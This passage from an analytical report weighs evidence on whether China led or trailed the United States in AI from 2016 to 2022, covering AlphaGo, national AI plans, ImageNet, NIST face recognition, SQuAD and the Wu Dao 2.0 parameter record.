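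AlphaGo was not the only professional-strength Go program for long. The Chinese company Tencent reportedly began work on a Go program, Fine Art, in early 2016. By the end of the year it played at the level of human professionals, and in March 2017, two months before Ke played AlphaGo in Wuzhen, it won an international tournament with about 30 entrants. AlphaGo did not enter, so the win does not show how far Fine Art trailed it. The gap was probably still large, since the version of AlphaGo that later beat Ke had won 60 games in a row against professionals online around New Year.

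Other developers caught up with human players too. In February 2017, the Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto released a free Go program that used deep learning, the family of methods based on large neural networks. In May 2018, Golaxy, another Chinese program, won 40 of 41 games against top players, even though it gave up the compensation points normally awarded to the player who moves second. DeepMind had published its method in detail, which let others copy it. China had a program of this kind within a year of the Seoul match, so the match did not show that China was unable to build one.

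The American advantage in compute lasted much longer. When Google revealed its TPUs in May 2016, they had already been running in its data centres for about a year, for services such as search and Street View, according to TOP500 (2016). Google estimated that the improvement in performance equalled three generations of ordinary chip progress. In its July 2017 AI plan, the Chinese government admitted that China was far behind in chips for machine learning and had produced no major original results, as *China’s Plan to ‘Lead’ in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) noted.

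The evidence on talent was more mixed. According to Tse and Wang, over 40% of the top AI papers of 2015 had at least one Chinese author, but some of these researchers may have worked at American universities and companies. Creemers and colleagues read Chinese technology companies' efforts to hire AI specialists abroad as a sign that China had fewer than it needed. Baidu, the Chinese search company, also lost its best-known AI scientist, Andrew Ng, in March 2017.

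Nobody measured deployment in those years in a way that allows a comparison between countries. China's advantage was its huge online population, which gave companies data and customers. Tencent's messaging app WeChat had nearly 900 million users in 2017. Creemers and colleagues expected private Chinese companies to be among the world leaders in several kinds of AI application by 2030, with or without a government plan. Today's kind of general-purpose model did not exist yet, and the ones that appeared later learned mainly from text, which AlphaGo did not use.

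Two years after the Seoul match, Ding (2018) made the best attempt to combine such indicators. In *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, he built an index from four inputs: hardware, data, research and algorithms, and the commercial AI sector. For each input he chose measures available for both countries and calculated each country's share of the world total. The United States scored 33 out of 100 and China 17. China was behind on everything except access to data.

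Because machine learning depends on data, Ding tested whether giving data more weight would change the result. Data would have to count for more than four times as much as each other input before China drew level with the United States. He called the index a first-cut estimate and warned readers to trust the relative sizes of the scores more than the exact numbers. China's score was about half that of the United States, which is a clear gap even with a generous allowance for error.

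The indicators from 2016 and 2017 and Ding's index in 2018 supported the claim that China was behind the United States, and no Chinese model had led Epoch AI's index by August 2026. But the matches added little support for the claim. Google's chips and the Chinese government's own list of weaknesses were better evidence, and concerned things that Tencent could not copy in a year. People who relied on the Seoul match in March 2016 could not have known about the chips, because Google had not yet announced its TPUs.

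The broader claim, that Western companies would dominate AI as they had dominated the internet, was partly right. They have led in frontier models and compute, but they did not win the Chinese market, and by 2026 developers around the world could also choose strong Chinese open-weight models.

### South Korea's pledge

On 17 March 2016, two days after Lee Sedol's last game against AlphaGo, South Korean President Park Geun-hye announced that the government would spend 1 trillion won (between $840 million and $860 million, according to press reports) on AI over five years. She said that thanks to the "AlphaGo shock", Koreans had learned "the importance of AI before it is too late", according to Gizmodo's *South Korea Will Try to Save Itself From the Inevitable Robot Takeover*. GovInsider's *South Korea to spend $840 million on AI research* reported that part of the money would go to a research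 centre that several companies were setting up near Seoul.

Few governments have linked a policy so openly to a demonstration. But two days is too short to design a five-year programme, and the companies were probably already preparing their research centre before the match. The defeat most likely expanded an existing idea, or at least made it easier to announce.

The money did not change South Korea's position quickly. The economist Park Dae-keun of Hanyang University told the New Zealand Herald that investing in AI had become "a popular government catchphrase" since the match, but that the country was still well behind others. Analysts in South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal* also thought South Korea would struggle to keep pace with China and the United States. The government planned to invest 10 trillion won in AI in 2026 alone, ten times its five-year pledge of 2016, according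 to Associated Press of Pakistan's *S. Korea eyes 10 tln-won investment in AI sector via state fund*. The country ranked third in notable models in 2025, but that came too late, and after too many other changes, to credit to the 2016 pledge.

### The origin of China's 2017 AI plan

China's cabinet, the State Council, published *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* on 20 July 2017, less than two months after Ke's last game. The plan set targets for 2020 and 2025 and aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The accompanying notice is dated 8 July, exactly six weeks after the game. Kai-Fu Lee drew attention to the short interval between the game and the plan. The South China Morning Post's *Here’s why China may regret the Pyrrhic victory* said the timing might be a coincidence, but that it was easy to see how the fear of losing to the Americans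 would have alarmed Beijing.

Ding called it a myth that the plan was the start of China's AI planning. The dates below come mostly from his report.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2015 | China launches "Internet Plus", an industrial policy that later covers AI |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| April 2016 | Chinese ministries publish a five-year plan for robotics |
| July 2016 | The government names 15 science "megaprojects", and AI is not one of them |
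| December 2016 | The engineer Pan Yunhe publishes his proposals for "AI 2.0" |
| February 2017 | AI 2.0 becomes the sixteenth megaproject, which brings substantial funding |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie |
| June 2017 | The city of Tianjin announces a $5 billion AI fund |
| July 2017 | The State Council publishes the national plan |

The Ke match in Wuzhen came too late to have started this process. Much of the technical content of the State Council's plan had appeared at least five months earlier in *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (Pan, 2016), whose topics included big data, crowd intelligence, systems that combine several media, hybrids of human and machine intelligence, and autonomous systems. The plan contains nearly the same list. In November 2017 the science ministry put Pan at the head of the 27-member committee that advised on carrying out the plan, according to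 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

The Seoul match is harder to rule out as a cause. Pan's proposals and the February 2017 decision both came after it, and Ding reported that two professors who had advised on the plan said AlphaGo's success prompted officials to reconsider AI strategy immediately. The professors were in a position to know, but they spoke anonymously, and Quartz reported their claim more modestly, saying the defeats had "played a role". The July 2016 list of megaprojects also counts against an immediate change, because it left out AI four months after Lee Sedol's defeat, but officials may have settled most of the list before March.

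Wu, Lu and Zhu (2020), who belonged to a group of experts involved in various stages of the plan, gave its dates as 2015 to 2030 in *Towards a new generation of artificial intelligence in China*. That would place its beginning before both matches. They may have been counting Internet Plus as its first stage, so the date is weak evidence that anyone was drafting an AI plan in 2015.

The government also had reasons unrelated to Go for wanting a plan. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces the plan to an economic strategy that included Made in China 2025, an industrial policy for moving into advanced manufacturing. Creemers and colleagues saw in it the habits of central planning and the interests of the Ministry of Science and Technology, which was losing influence and could use AI to stay relevant. They described a document full of compromises between agencies. Such compromises take time to negotiate,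 which is another reason to doubt that the government produced the plan in six weeks in the summer of 2017.

China would probably have adopted a national AI plan without AlphaGo, though perhaps later or with less ambition. The Seoul match plausibly made AI a higher priority for officials already working on it. The Wuzhen match may have affected when the plan was announced, and it gave journalists a simple explanation for the plan.

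AlphaGo may have affected investors and students more than officials. Kai-Fu Lee described a surge of interest immediately after the Seoul match, with students enrolling in AI courses and companies changing direction. In 2017 Chinese startups received 48% of the world's venture funding for AI, more than American startups for the first time. Lee presented the money as a response to the government's plan, but the plan came out in late July, so part of the year's investment must have come first. He also wrote that some founders had only rebranded their companies as AI businesses, so some of the increase came from relabeling.

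These reactions complicate the two-year check. If a defeat persuades people that their country is behind, they may spend more and narrow the gap, which makes the original claim look less accurate. In this case the extra effort did not close the gap within two years. It may have contributed to China's later gains, but nobody has separated its effect from that of the policies already under way.

Commentators soon called China's plan a Sputnik moment for Washington in turn, the South China Morning Post noted. According to American Affairs, policymakers and business commentators used the phrase again in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that surprised the United States.

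## Chinese records in image, face and reading tests, 2015 to 2018

Unlike the AlphaGo matches, some AI tests from the same years compared China and the United States directly, because teams from both countries took them under the same rules. Between 2015 and 2018, teams working in China won the best-known image recognition contest and ranked first in US government tests of face recognition. In January 2018, the Chinese company Alibaba scored above a human benchmark in a reading test. The face recognition results matched a real national strength, though in a narrow field. The image results were better evidence about Chinese researchers than about Chinese companies, and the reading result predicted very little.

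### The ImageNet contest

ImageNet contains more than 14 million images, hand-labelled in over 20,000 categories. In 2010 researchers began a yearly contest using about 1.2 million of the images, in 1,000 categories. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains that every team trained on the same images and that the organisers scored every entry on the same held-out test.

The main score was the *top-5 error*, the share of images for which the correct label was not among a system's five guesses. Systems had five guesses because a photograph often shows several objects but has only one official label. The winner's error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 6.7% in 2014, when Google won.

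Teams also competed to beat a human error rate of 5.1%, set by one person who had practised the categories before labelling 1,500 images. A second person, on a smaller sample, got 12.0% wrong, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). Microsoft researchers reported an error rate of 4.94% in February 2015, but cautioned in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) that this did not show that machines were better than people at recognising objects in general.

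Baidu then claimed the record, reporting an error of 4.58% in *Deep Image* (2015), compared with about 4.8% for Microsoft and Google. BBC's *Chinese search giant Baidu disqualified from AI test* recalled that people had seen this as a significant victory for a relative newcomer to AI. But on 2 June 2015 the organisers announced that Baidu's team had used at least 30 accounts to send at least 200 entries to the test server in under six months, according to ImageNet (2015). The limit was two a week, or about 48 over the period. In March the team had sent more than 40 in five days.

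The extra entries mattered because the server returned a score each time. A team could submit many similar versions and keep the one that happened to score best. It could also use the scores to choose its next experiment, in effect training on the test. The organisers thought the advantage would be small but possibly significant. Baidu led Google by only about 0.2 percentage points, so even a small advantage could explain the lead. The organisers ruled that Baidu's results were not directly comparable with other teams' and asked the company not to submit entries for 12 months. The team apologised for what it called a mistake, and Baidu later dismissed the team's lead scientist, as Chen reported in the South China Morning Post. Baidu was probably close to Google and Microsoft, but the evidence did not show that it was ahead.

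Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing, Microsoft Research Asia, won the 2015 contest with an error of 3.57%. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, described the winning method, known as ResNet. A neural network processes an image through a series of layers. More layers can capture more complex patterns, but they make the network harder to train. ResNet adds shortcuts around groups of layers. A group that receives the input *x* calculates a correction F(*x*) and passes on

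y = F(x) + x.

If the input needs no change, the group of layers can learn a correction of zero and pass it on as is. These shortcuts let the team train networks of up to 152 layers, eight times as many as in VGG, a strong design from 2014.

The Beijing team won narrowly in classification, where the runner-up's error was 3.58%. Its lead was much clearer in object detection, which requires a system to find each object in a picture. It had the best result for 194 of the 200 object types, according to ImageNet's published results.

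| Year | Winner in classification | Where the team worked | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | Google, United States | 6.7% |
| 2015 | MSRA | Beijing, for Microsoft | 3.57% |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | China, for the Ministry of Public Security | 2.99% |
| 2017 | WMW | Momenta, Beijing (two members) and the University of Oxford (one) | 2.25% |

The 2016 winners worked at a research institute of China's Ministry of Public Security, which oversees the police. They combined several existing designs, including ResNet and Google's Inception, and gave more weight to the more accurate models. They beat a team from Facebook and the University of California, San Diego by only 0.04 percentage points, or four images in 10,000. Kaiming He, ResNet's lead author, had moved to Facebook and was on the losing team. Another Chinese entrant, the surveillance camera maker Hikvision, won that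 year's scene classification task and said its work on the contest could improve products that recognise vehicles, number plates and faces.

The 2017 winners extended existing designs with a small component that works out which of a layer's features matter most for each image and strengthens them. *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* (2017) describes their best single network, which built on ResNeXt, the design from the Facebook and San Diego team. ImageNet's 2017 classification ranking includes teams from China, Singapore, Japan and South Korea but no American company or university. The organisers ended the classification contest after that year, when there was little error left to remove. The last Chinese win therefore came when the leading American laboratories no longer took part, a case much like Sarvam AI's mathematics score.

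Several Chinese teams did well in image recognition in successive years, against strong American entries until 2016, so the claim that they had reached the front rank was accurate. But a claim that China led in AI would have been wrong, because the winners relied on American chips and on designs from American companies, and Ding's index for 2018 still put China well behind.

### Where the ResNet authors went

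Microsoft, an American company, owned ResNet, but the four researchers who developed it, Kaiming He, Xiangyu Zhang, Shaoqing Ren and Jian Sun, were Chinese. All had taken their degrees at Chinese universities, including Kaiming He's doctorate in Hong Kong. According to Matt Sheehan's *Who Benefits From American AI Research in China?* (MacroPolo, 2019), none of them appears to have lived or worked outside China before the ResNet paper. Microsoft published the method immediately, so its competitors could use it too, and DeepMind built it into AlphaGo Zero.

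By 2019 all four had left Microsoft. Kaiming He went to Facebook in California and is now a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with a part-time post at Google DeepMind, according to his page, *Kaiming He 何恺明*. Zhang and Sun joined Megvii, a Chinese face recognition company that the US government put on a trade blacklist in 2019 over surveillance in the Xinjiang region. Ren co-founded Momenta, the driverless car company whose engineers won the 2017 contest. Ren moved to the carmaker NIO in 2020 and took a university post in 2025, according to *Shaoqing Ren*, a profile by the University of Science and Technology of China.

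Three of the four researchers went on to work for Chinese companies. Four people are a tiny sample, and their fame gave them unusual choices, so their careers cannot show how Chinese researchers behave in general. But much of the skill behind the 2015 win stayed in China, even though a table of winners by owner would credit the win to the United States. MacroPolo suggests that Microsoft's Beijing laboratory was perhaps the most important institution in the growth of Chinese AI, since its former staff included Alibaba's chief technology officer and Baidu's president. Skill also moved from China to the United States. The Carnegie Endowment notes that researchers from China have contributed at least as much to top American AI papers as researchers from the United States.

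### Face recognition and the NIST tests

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition software that developers choose to submit. Its Face Recognition Vendor Test used photographs from American border control and criminal investigations, according to Biometric Update's *Yitu Technology ranks first in NIST global facial recognition benchmark test*. NIST runs the software itself on images that developers do not have, so the test is held-out.

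In the simplest version, the software compares two photographs and gives a score for how alike the faces are. It accepts them as the same person if the score reaches a threshold *t*. This can go wrong in two ways:

- false match rate = share of pairs showing different people that score *t* or more
- false non-match rate = share of pairs showing the same person that score below *t*

Raising the threshold for declaring a match reduces false matches but increases false non-matches, in which a system rejects two photos of the same person. To compare systems fairly, NIST fixes the false match rate, for example at one in 100,000, and ranks the systems by their false non-match rate.

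In 2017 Yitu, a Shanghai company, came first in four categories, ahead of the established French supplier OT-Morpho and the Russian company Vocord. In the November 2018 ranking, Yitu's software took the first two places, and software from SenseTime, another Chinese company, took the next two. A state research institute in Shenzhen came fifth and Megvii eighth (TechNode, 2018).

The Chinese press treated the results as a national success. The technology site Leiphone said in its headline that Chinese AI algorithms were still leading the world. The state news agency Xinhua, in China Daily's *Chinese AI teams win big in global facial recognition competition* (2018), said Chinese teams had taken the top five places in a global competition. EqualOcean's *Yitu Won the Global Facial Recognition Competition for the Third Time, Consecutively* credited the top five places to five Chinese companies,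 but two companies and one institute held them, because a developer could enter more than one algorithm.

Calling the test a competition was also misleading, because NIST ranks only the developers that take part. TechNode said the test was the official guide for US government purchases, but Wired found little overlap between the top-ranked developers and the companies that supplied the government, according to Biometric Update's *Yitu Technology*. The top places may have been good advertising, but they did not bring the Chinese companies much business with the agencies whose photographs they had matched.

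Domestic use of the technology was better evidence of national strength than test scores. Police in Guiyang used Yitu's system, and in July 2018 Yitu and SenseTime were preparing bids to supply Beijing's new $12 billion airport. SenseTime had raised about $1.63 billion from investors. China therefore had more than one strong company, with customers and money as well as good scores. Through police forces and airports, these companies could also sell to a government eager to use the technology on a very large scale, an advantage few Western suppliers had.

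China did lead in face recognition, both in accuracy and in domestic use. The evidence for 2018 does not establish how much Chinese companies sold abroad, because test rankings do not measure sales. The broader headline that Chinese AI was leading the world was not justified, because a system that matches faces does nothing else.

By March 2024, Chinese companies were much less prominent at the top of the NIST ranking, though Megvii was still near it. With the false match rate fixed at one in 100,000, the Emirati company G42 came second, wrongly rejecting 0.04% of genuine pairs. QazSmartVision.AI from Kazakhstan and the American company Paravision tied just behind it at 0.05% (Perala, 2024). G42 and Paravision differed by one pair in 10,000, so the order of the leaders meant little by then. A country with few AI specialists could also have a company among the best in the world at this task.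 The strongest evidence in 2018 was therefore the number of Chinese organisations near the top and the demand for their products, rather than Yitu's first place.

### The reading test

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) contains more than 100,000 questions that online workers wrote about Wikipedia passages. In *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) required each answer to be a segment of the passage, such as a name, date or phrase. Their simple program scored 51.0% on the F1 measure described below, compared with 86.8% for people.

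The test has two scores. *Exact match* is the percentage of answers that are identical to one of the reference answers. The F1 score gives partial credit for words in common. If P is the share of the system's words that appear in the reference answer, and R is the share of the reference answer's words that the system found, then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

If the reference answer is "northern France" and the system answers "France", precision is 1 and recall is 0.5. The answer earns an F1 score of 0.67 but counts as wrong under exact match.

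In January 2018, systems from Alibaba and Microsoft scored slightly higher than people on the exact match measure of a reading test, and news headlines announced that AI had beaten humans at reading. The human scores were 82.3% for exact match and 91.2% for F1, according to *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020). No system passed the human F1 score until September 2018, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021).

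The human score was also a weak standard. The researchers took one online worker's answer to each question and checked it against other workers' answers. According to *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), they had advised workers to answer five questions in two minutes at a rate of $9 an hour, which is 24 seconds and six cents per question. A worker who marked a slightly longer phrase than the others lost the exact match point even if everyone had understood the passage. *NewsQA* (2016) used its own method to measure human F1 on the same test at 80.7%, compared with the 90.5% it quoted from SQuAD's creators, so a system scoring 85% would have beaten people by one measure but not the other.

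Researchers also objected that a system could do well by finding the right stretch of text without understanding it. If a passage about a bridge contains only one year, for example, a program can answer "When did it open?" by picking out the year. Every question in the original test had an answer in the passage, so a system never had to recognise when the passage did not contain one. The next version of SQuAD included unanswerable questions for this reason. *English Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets* (2021), a survey of such tests, adds that human scores vary with the reader's age, interest and knowledge of the subject.

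The result was even weaker evidence about which country led. Microsoft did about as well as Alibaba in the same month, so even readers who took the headlines at face value had no reason to think that China was ahead. The result did show that a Chinese company could match a leading American one on a popular language test, but that equality did not last into the era of general-purpose language models, when Chinese developers took more than a year to match GPT-4. Neither the claim that AI could read better than people nor any inference from it about China's position in language AI proved reliable.

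### Why the lead did not carry over to language models

Compute was one reason. The 2017 ImageNet winners trained one of their models on 64 Nvidia graphics cards in 20 hours. Nvidia rated each card at about 11 trillion operations a second, so the run used at most

64 × 1.1 × 10¹³ × 72,000 ≈ 5 × 10¹⁹ operations.

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly 400,000 times as many. The comparison leaves out the team's other experiments, but they could not close a gap that large. A start-up could afford to compete for an image record in 2017, but five years later only a few companies, most of them American, could afford to train a leading language model.

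Chinese recognition companies also had little reason to spend heavily on models that wrote text, because their contracts with police forces and airports paid for better cameras and software. According to Turing Post, Yan Junjie, a vice president at SenseTime, saw its vision models turn into individual projects and then into maintenance work, with no plan to build general intelligence. Megvii's lead in vision did not make it a secure business, and it tried and failed to list its shares, according to Tech Buzz China's *YIN Qi (印奇)* (2026).

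Chinese research on language AI also started from foreign designs. A Stanford Review opinion article argued that Chinese universities in 2021 were mostly adapting American language models for local use, and that the most important Chinese vision papers had come from Microsoft's laboratory. Its dismissal of Chinese research is too sweeping, since the 2017 ImageNet winners worked mainly at a Chinese start-up. But a team could set a record in image recognition by improving a published design, and that did not guarantee it would be first with a new kind of system.

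However, some of the people who built the recognition systems later helped build Chinese language models. Yan left SenseTime after more than six years and founded MiniMax, a Shanghai developer of general-purpose models, according to MiniMax's *Management Team*. Xiangyu Zhang, who co-wrote the ResNet paper, is chief scientist of StepFun, another Shanghai developer. In January 2026 StepFun raised $719 million and made Megvii co-founder Yin Qi its chairman, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Firm Stepfun Raises USD719 Mln for Model Development*. Investors now treat experience at SenseTime as a good sign in a founder, according to KrASIA's *After DJI, SenseTime alumni emerge as a new draw for investors*.

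This is good evidence that the image and face records reflected a pool of people whose skills were useful beyond vision. But the effect took much longer than two years to appear, and Yan and Zhang had to leave the companies that had been strong in recognition. The effect also explains only part of China's later progress. Neither MiniMax nor StepFun made any of the top-scoring Chinese models on Epoch AI's index at the dates examined earlier, so they have added more to the number of capable Chinese laboratories than to the performance of the best one.

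## Wu Dao 2.0 and the parameter record, 2021

On 1 June 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) announced Wu Dao 2.0, an AI system for language and images with 1.75 trillion parameters. BAAI is a non-profit institute founded in 2018 with support from China's science ministry and the city of Beijing. The best-known language model of the time, OpenAI's GPT-3, had 175 billion. Many news outlets took the tenfold difference as a sign that China had overtaken the leading American laboratories, but the counts could not show this, because the two models used their parameters in different ways and nobody outside the project could measure how well Wu Dao 2.0 performed.

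### What the press made of the number

Feng's South China Morning Post report, *US-China tech war*, said BAAI's Wu Dao 2.0 had "surpassed" Google's and OpenAI's models. TechRadar's *China outstrips GPT-3 with even more ambitious AI language model* also called it more sophisticated than either company's models. Tom's Hardware's *China Says WuDao 2.0 AI Is an Even Better Conversationalist* made the reasoning clearest, inferring that Wu Dao 2.0 was "likely better" at its tasks because the rival models had fewer parameters.

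Some reporters drew conclusions about whole countries from the launch. That week, VentureBeat wrote that American superiority in AI was "an increasingly dim prospect". China's state-run Global Times, in *Beijing AI academy unveils world's largest pre-trained deep learning model* (2021), described the launch as the latest signal of the country's ambition to lead the world in AI.

A few reports were more careful. Du (2021), in *Chinese AI lab challenges Google, OpenAI*, wrote that BAAI had "toppled" OpenAI only in the number of parameters it could train, and warned that such numbers give an incomplete picture. Du added that a laboratory might want the record because big numbers attract attention, which helps with hiring and business. Feng noted that the United States kept an edge through its dominance in semiconductors.

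VentureBeat also reported a more modest interpretation from Jack Clark, whom it described as OpenAI's policy director. Clark saw Wu Dao 2.0 as an example of "model diffusion", in which many companies and governments build systems like GPT-3. Developers in Russia, France and South Korea were doing the same on a smaller scale. Clark's interpretation assumed only that China could build large models, which was true.

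### Why the two counts were not comparable

A neural network multiplies incoming signals by its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and adds up the results, so each parameter in use costs about two arithmetic operations, a multiplication and an addition, for every word the model processes. (Models actually work on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words.)

GPT-3 is a *dense* model, which means that it uses all its parameters to process every word. Wu Dao 2.0 was a *mixture-of-experts* model, a type of *sparse* model. Such a model contains many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small component called a gate selects only a few of them to process each word. *FastMoE* (2021), which describes the software behind Wu Dao 2.0, illustrates this with a gate that selects two experts.

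The Tsinghua University group that built the model later gave enough detail for a rough calculation. Tsinghua KEG's *GLM-130B*, a 2022 account of the group's next large model, describes the 1.75 trillion version of Wu Dao as a dense model of 4.8 billion parameters extended with 480 experts. Suppose that the 4.8 billion consisted of one expert and a shared part that works on every word, and that all the experts were the same size. In billions of parameters:

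- shared part + 1 expert = 4.8
- shared part + 480 experts = 1,750

Subtracting the first line from the second gives 479 experts = 1,745.2, so each expert has about 3.6 billion parameters and the shared part about 1.2 billion. If the gate picks two experts, the number of parameters working on each word is

1.2 + 2 × 3.6 = 8.4 billion.

Wu Dao 2.0 has ten times as many parameters as GPT-3 but would use about a twentieth as many operations per word, roughly 17 billion against 350 billion.

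Tsinghua KEG did not state how many experts processed each word, but the conclusion would hold for numbers well above two. With eight experts, as in several recent Chinese models, about 30 billion parameters would be active, roughly a sixth of GPT-3's. Matching GPT-3's computation would take about 48 experts per word.

The idle parameters still help, because different experts can learn different things, and storing and coordinating them all takes considerable engineering skill. But they add much less than the same number of parameters in a dense model. Tsinghua KEG acknowledged in 2022 that mixture-of-experts models did not perform as well as dense models of the same scale.

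The fairer comparison was with Google's Switch Transformer, another mixture-of-experts model. It was unveiled in January 2021 with 1.6 trillion parameters, and Wu Dao 2.0 was about 9% larger. The advance was partly in software. According to *FastMoE*, the only earlier system for training such models at scale depended on Google's own chips and software, while FastMoE ran on ordinary graphics processors and was free for anyone to use. China's Science and Technology Daily reported this as a breakthrough past foreign technical bottlenecks in Hua (2021), *全球最大智能模型“悟道2.0”在京发布* ("World's largest intelligent model, Wu Dao 2.0, released in Beijing"). The claim was reasonable for the software, but it was not evidence of the model's quality.

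Tsinghua University's own publicity contained the same confusion. *A big new player in large-scale natural-language AI* compared a Wu Dao model of 198 billion parameters, which needed 320 graphics processors, with GPT-3, which used 10,000. The Wu Dao model was again a mixture of experts, so much of the apparent reduction in processors came from comparing a sparse model with a dense one.

### What outsiders could check

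BAAI disclosed that it trained Wu Dao 2.0 on 4.9 terabytes of images and text, including 1.2 terabytes of text in each of Chinese and English, and that it used both supercomputers and conventional graphics processors. It did not publish a paper that clearly described the 1.75-trillion-parameter model, as Ding and Xiao (2023) pointed out in *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*. They studied 26 large Chinese models from 2020 to 2022, using papers, interviews with researchers, and discussions on Chinese social media, and judged Wu Dao 2.0 "overhyped".

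Wu Dao 2.0 was a family of models, though reporters had described a single system that could write poems, draw pictures and predict the shapes of proteins. Engadget's *China's gigantic multi-modal AI is no one-trick pony*, for example, described a mammoth AI seemingly able to do everything GPT-3 could, and more. Separate models did much of this work, and some were small. The most impressive result of the launch came from the image generator, CogView, which had four billion parameters. BAAI reported that it beat OpenAI's DALL-E, which had 12 billion.

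According to Ding and Xiao, CogView's developers had to translate captions for the comparison it won, and its best score was on a version of the test that used blurred images. BAAI claimed records on nine international benchmarks for the Wu Dao 2.0 series, but these did not show what the 1.75-trillion-parameter model could do. Ding and Xiao also said that Wu Dao 2.0's results might not be comparable with GPT-3's on some benchmarks because the testers may have worded their prompts differently.

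Months later, in January 2022, *DeepSpeed-MoE*, a paper on a competing training system, noted that results from complete large-scale training runs with FastMoE "are not available yet".

Readers already had reasons to be sceptical in 2021. In a forum thread on the announcement, *Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announces 1.75*, commenters explained that a mixture of experts separates the number of parameters from the amount of computation, and called computation the harder measure to fake. One repeated hearsay that Wu Dao scored well below GPT-3 on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, but another doubted that an English test was fair to a model trained largely on Chinese. Zeta Alpha's *FastMoE and Wu Dao 2.0* (2021), an interview with two of the developers published that July, described the number of parameters as "not a success by itself".

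### China's position in 2021

Ding and Xiao's figures on training compute show more clearly where China stood. The table below converts the compute they reported for four models into total operations. For the two Chinese dense models, the totals in Ding and Xiao's summary table differ from these by about 15%.

| Model | Developer | Type | Parameters | Training compute in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
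| GPT-3 | OpenAI | dense | 175 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| PanGu-α | Huawei and partners | dense | 207 billion | 6.9 × 10²² |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur | dense | 245 billion | 3.5 × 10²³ |
| M6-10T | Alibaba | mixture of experts | 10 trillion | 5.5 × 10²¹ |
| Wu Dao 2.0 | BAAI | mixture of experts | 1.75 trillion | not published |

Alibaba's M6-10T broke Wu Dao 2.0's parameter record in October 2021, four months after Wu Dao 2.0 launched. It had 57 times as many parameters as GPT-3 but used about a 57th as much compute. Alibaba trained it on 512 graphics processors in ten days. A record that took so little compute to break was a poor guide to which country had the most computing power.

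Parameter counts can mislead even among dense models. PanGu-α was larger than GPT-3 but was trained with only about a fifth as much compute, because Huawei's team stopped training after 40 billion tokens. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study showed that more training data may matter as much as a larger model, and the race to build larger models slowed.

Yuan 1.0 is the best evidence in China's favour. It matched GPT-3's training compute 17 months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, so at least one Chinese company could train a model at that scale. But only three of the 26 projects reported training without Nvidia's chips, and several were short of compute. Alibaba trained one model for 35 days instead of the planned 120.

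BAAI had assembled more than 100 scientists from several organisations, including Tsinghua, Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. BAAI's chairman, Zhang Hongjiang, had co-founded Microsoft's Beijing laboratory, and its board included Jian Sun, one of the four ResNet researchers. The group was strong, but its size did not show how it compared with OpenAI or Google.

There was little deployment to measure. BAAI announced 22 partners, including the phone maker Xiaomi and the delivery company Meituan, and Tsinghua University mentioned talks with Alibaba and the Xinhua news agency. These partnerships and talks show interest in the model, but not that anyone used it. OpenAI did not offer GPT-3 in China, so a domestic model that worked well enough had a protected market.

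Ding and Xiao concluded from parameter counts and scores on Western benchmarks that the top Chinese models did not perform far behind Western ones. Parameter counts are weak evidence, for the reasons above, but the benchmark scores are better. In July 2021, the English version of Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 set a record on SuperGLUE, a set of language comprehension tasks. ERNIE 3.0 had ten billion parameters, so it too was much smaller than the models in the headlines. But its record did not show that China had a match for GPT-3's general ability to write text.

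### The same team a year later

The team behind the 1.75-trillion-parameter model soon gave a more realistic picture of where it stood. In December 2021, Tang Jie, the Tsinghua professor who led Wu Dao, and his colleagues began planning GLM-130B, a dense model with 130 billion parameters that they intended to release for anyone to download and test.

Tsinghua KEG reported that no organisation was willing to sponsor such a large project and make the result freely available. In March 2022, nine months after the headlines about China surpassing OpenAI, the team was still short of computing power. Training began on 6 May, after the start-up Zhipu AI provided 96 servers with eight Nvidia A100 processors each. Ding and Xiao's table lists 96 processors instead of 96 servers, so its compute estimate of 4.6 × 10²² FLOP is probably too low by a factor of eight. The corrected figure would be about 3.7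 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly more than was used to train GPT-3.

By 3 July 2022, GLM-130B had scored 44.8% on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, less than one point above GPT-3. On LAMBADA it scored 80.2% to GPT-3's 76.2%. OpenAI had announced GPT-3 in May 2020, so Tang's team caught up with GPT-3 on these English tests about 26 months later. The team reported its own scores but published the code and the model so that others could check them. GLM-130B therefore gives a much firmer estimate of the gap than Wu Dao 2.0 did, and that estimate puts the team well behind OpenAI in June 2021.

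The 1.75-trillion-parameter model had almost disappeared from public view by 2023. In January of that year BAAI was running a Wu Dao platform, one of only four services or models that Ding and Xiao found open to the public, but they still considered the 1.75-trillion-parameter model's abilities difficult to assess. In May 2023 Tang's colleague Dong (2023) gave a talk, *From GLM-130B to ChatGLM*, whose timeline of the team's work omitted the model. At the end of 2023 the best Chinese model on Epoch AI's index was Yi-34B, from another developer.

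Tang (2024) wrote in his slides, *GLM*, that the arrival of ChatGPT and GPT-4 showed that his team's research on large models was still a generation behind OpenAI's.

The claim that China had overtaken OpenAI and Google was inaccurate. It had no sound support in June 2021, and two years later the leading models were American. Clark's more modest claim, that the ability to build large models was spreading, was correct, since Chinese developers released several models of GPT-3's size or larger.

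### From Wu Dao to Z.ai

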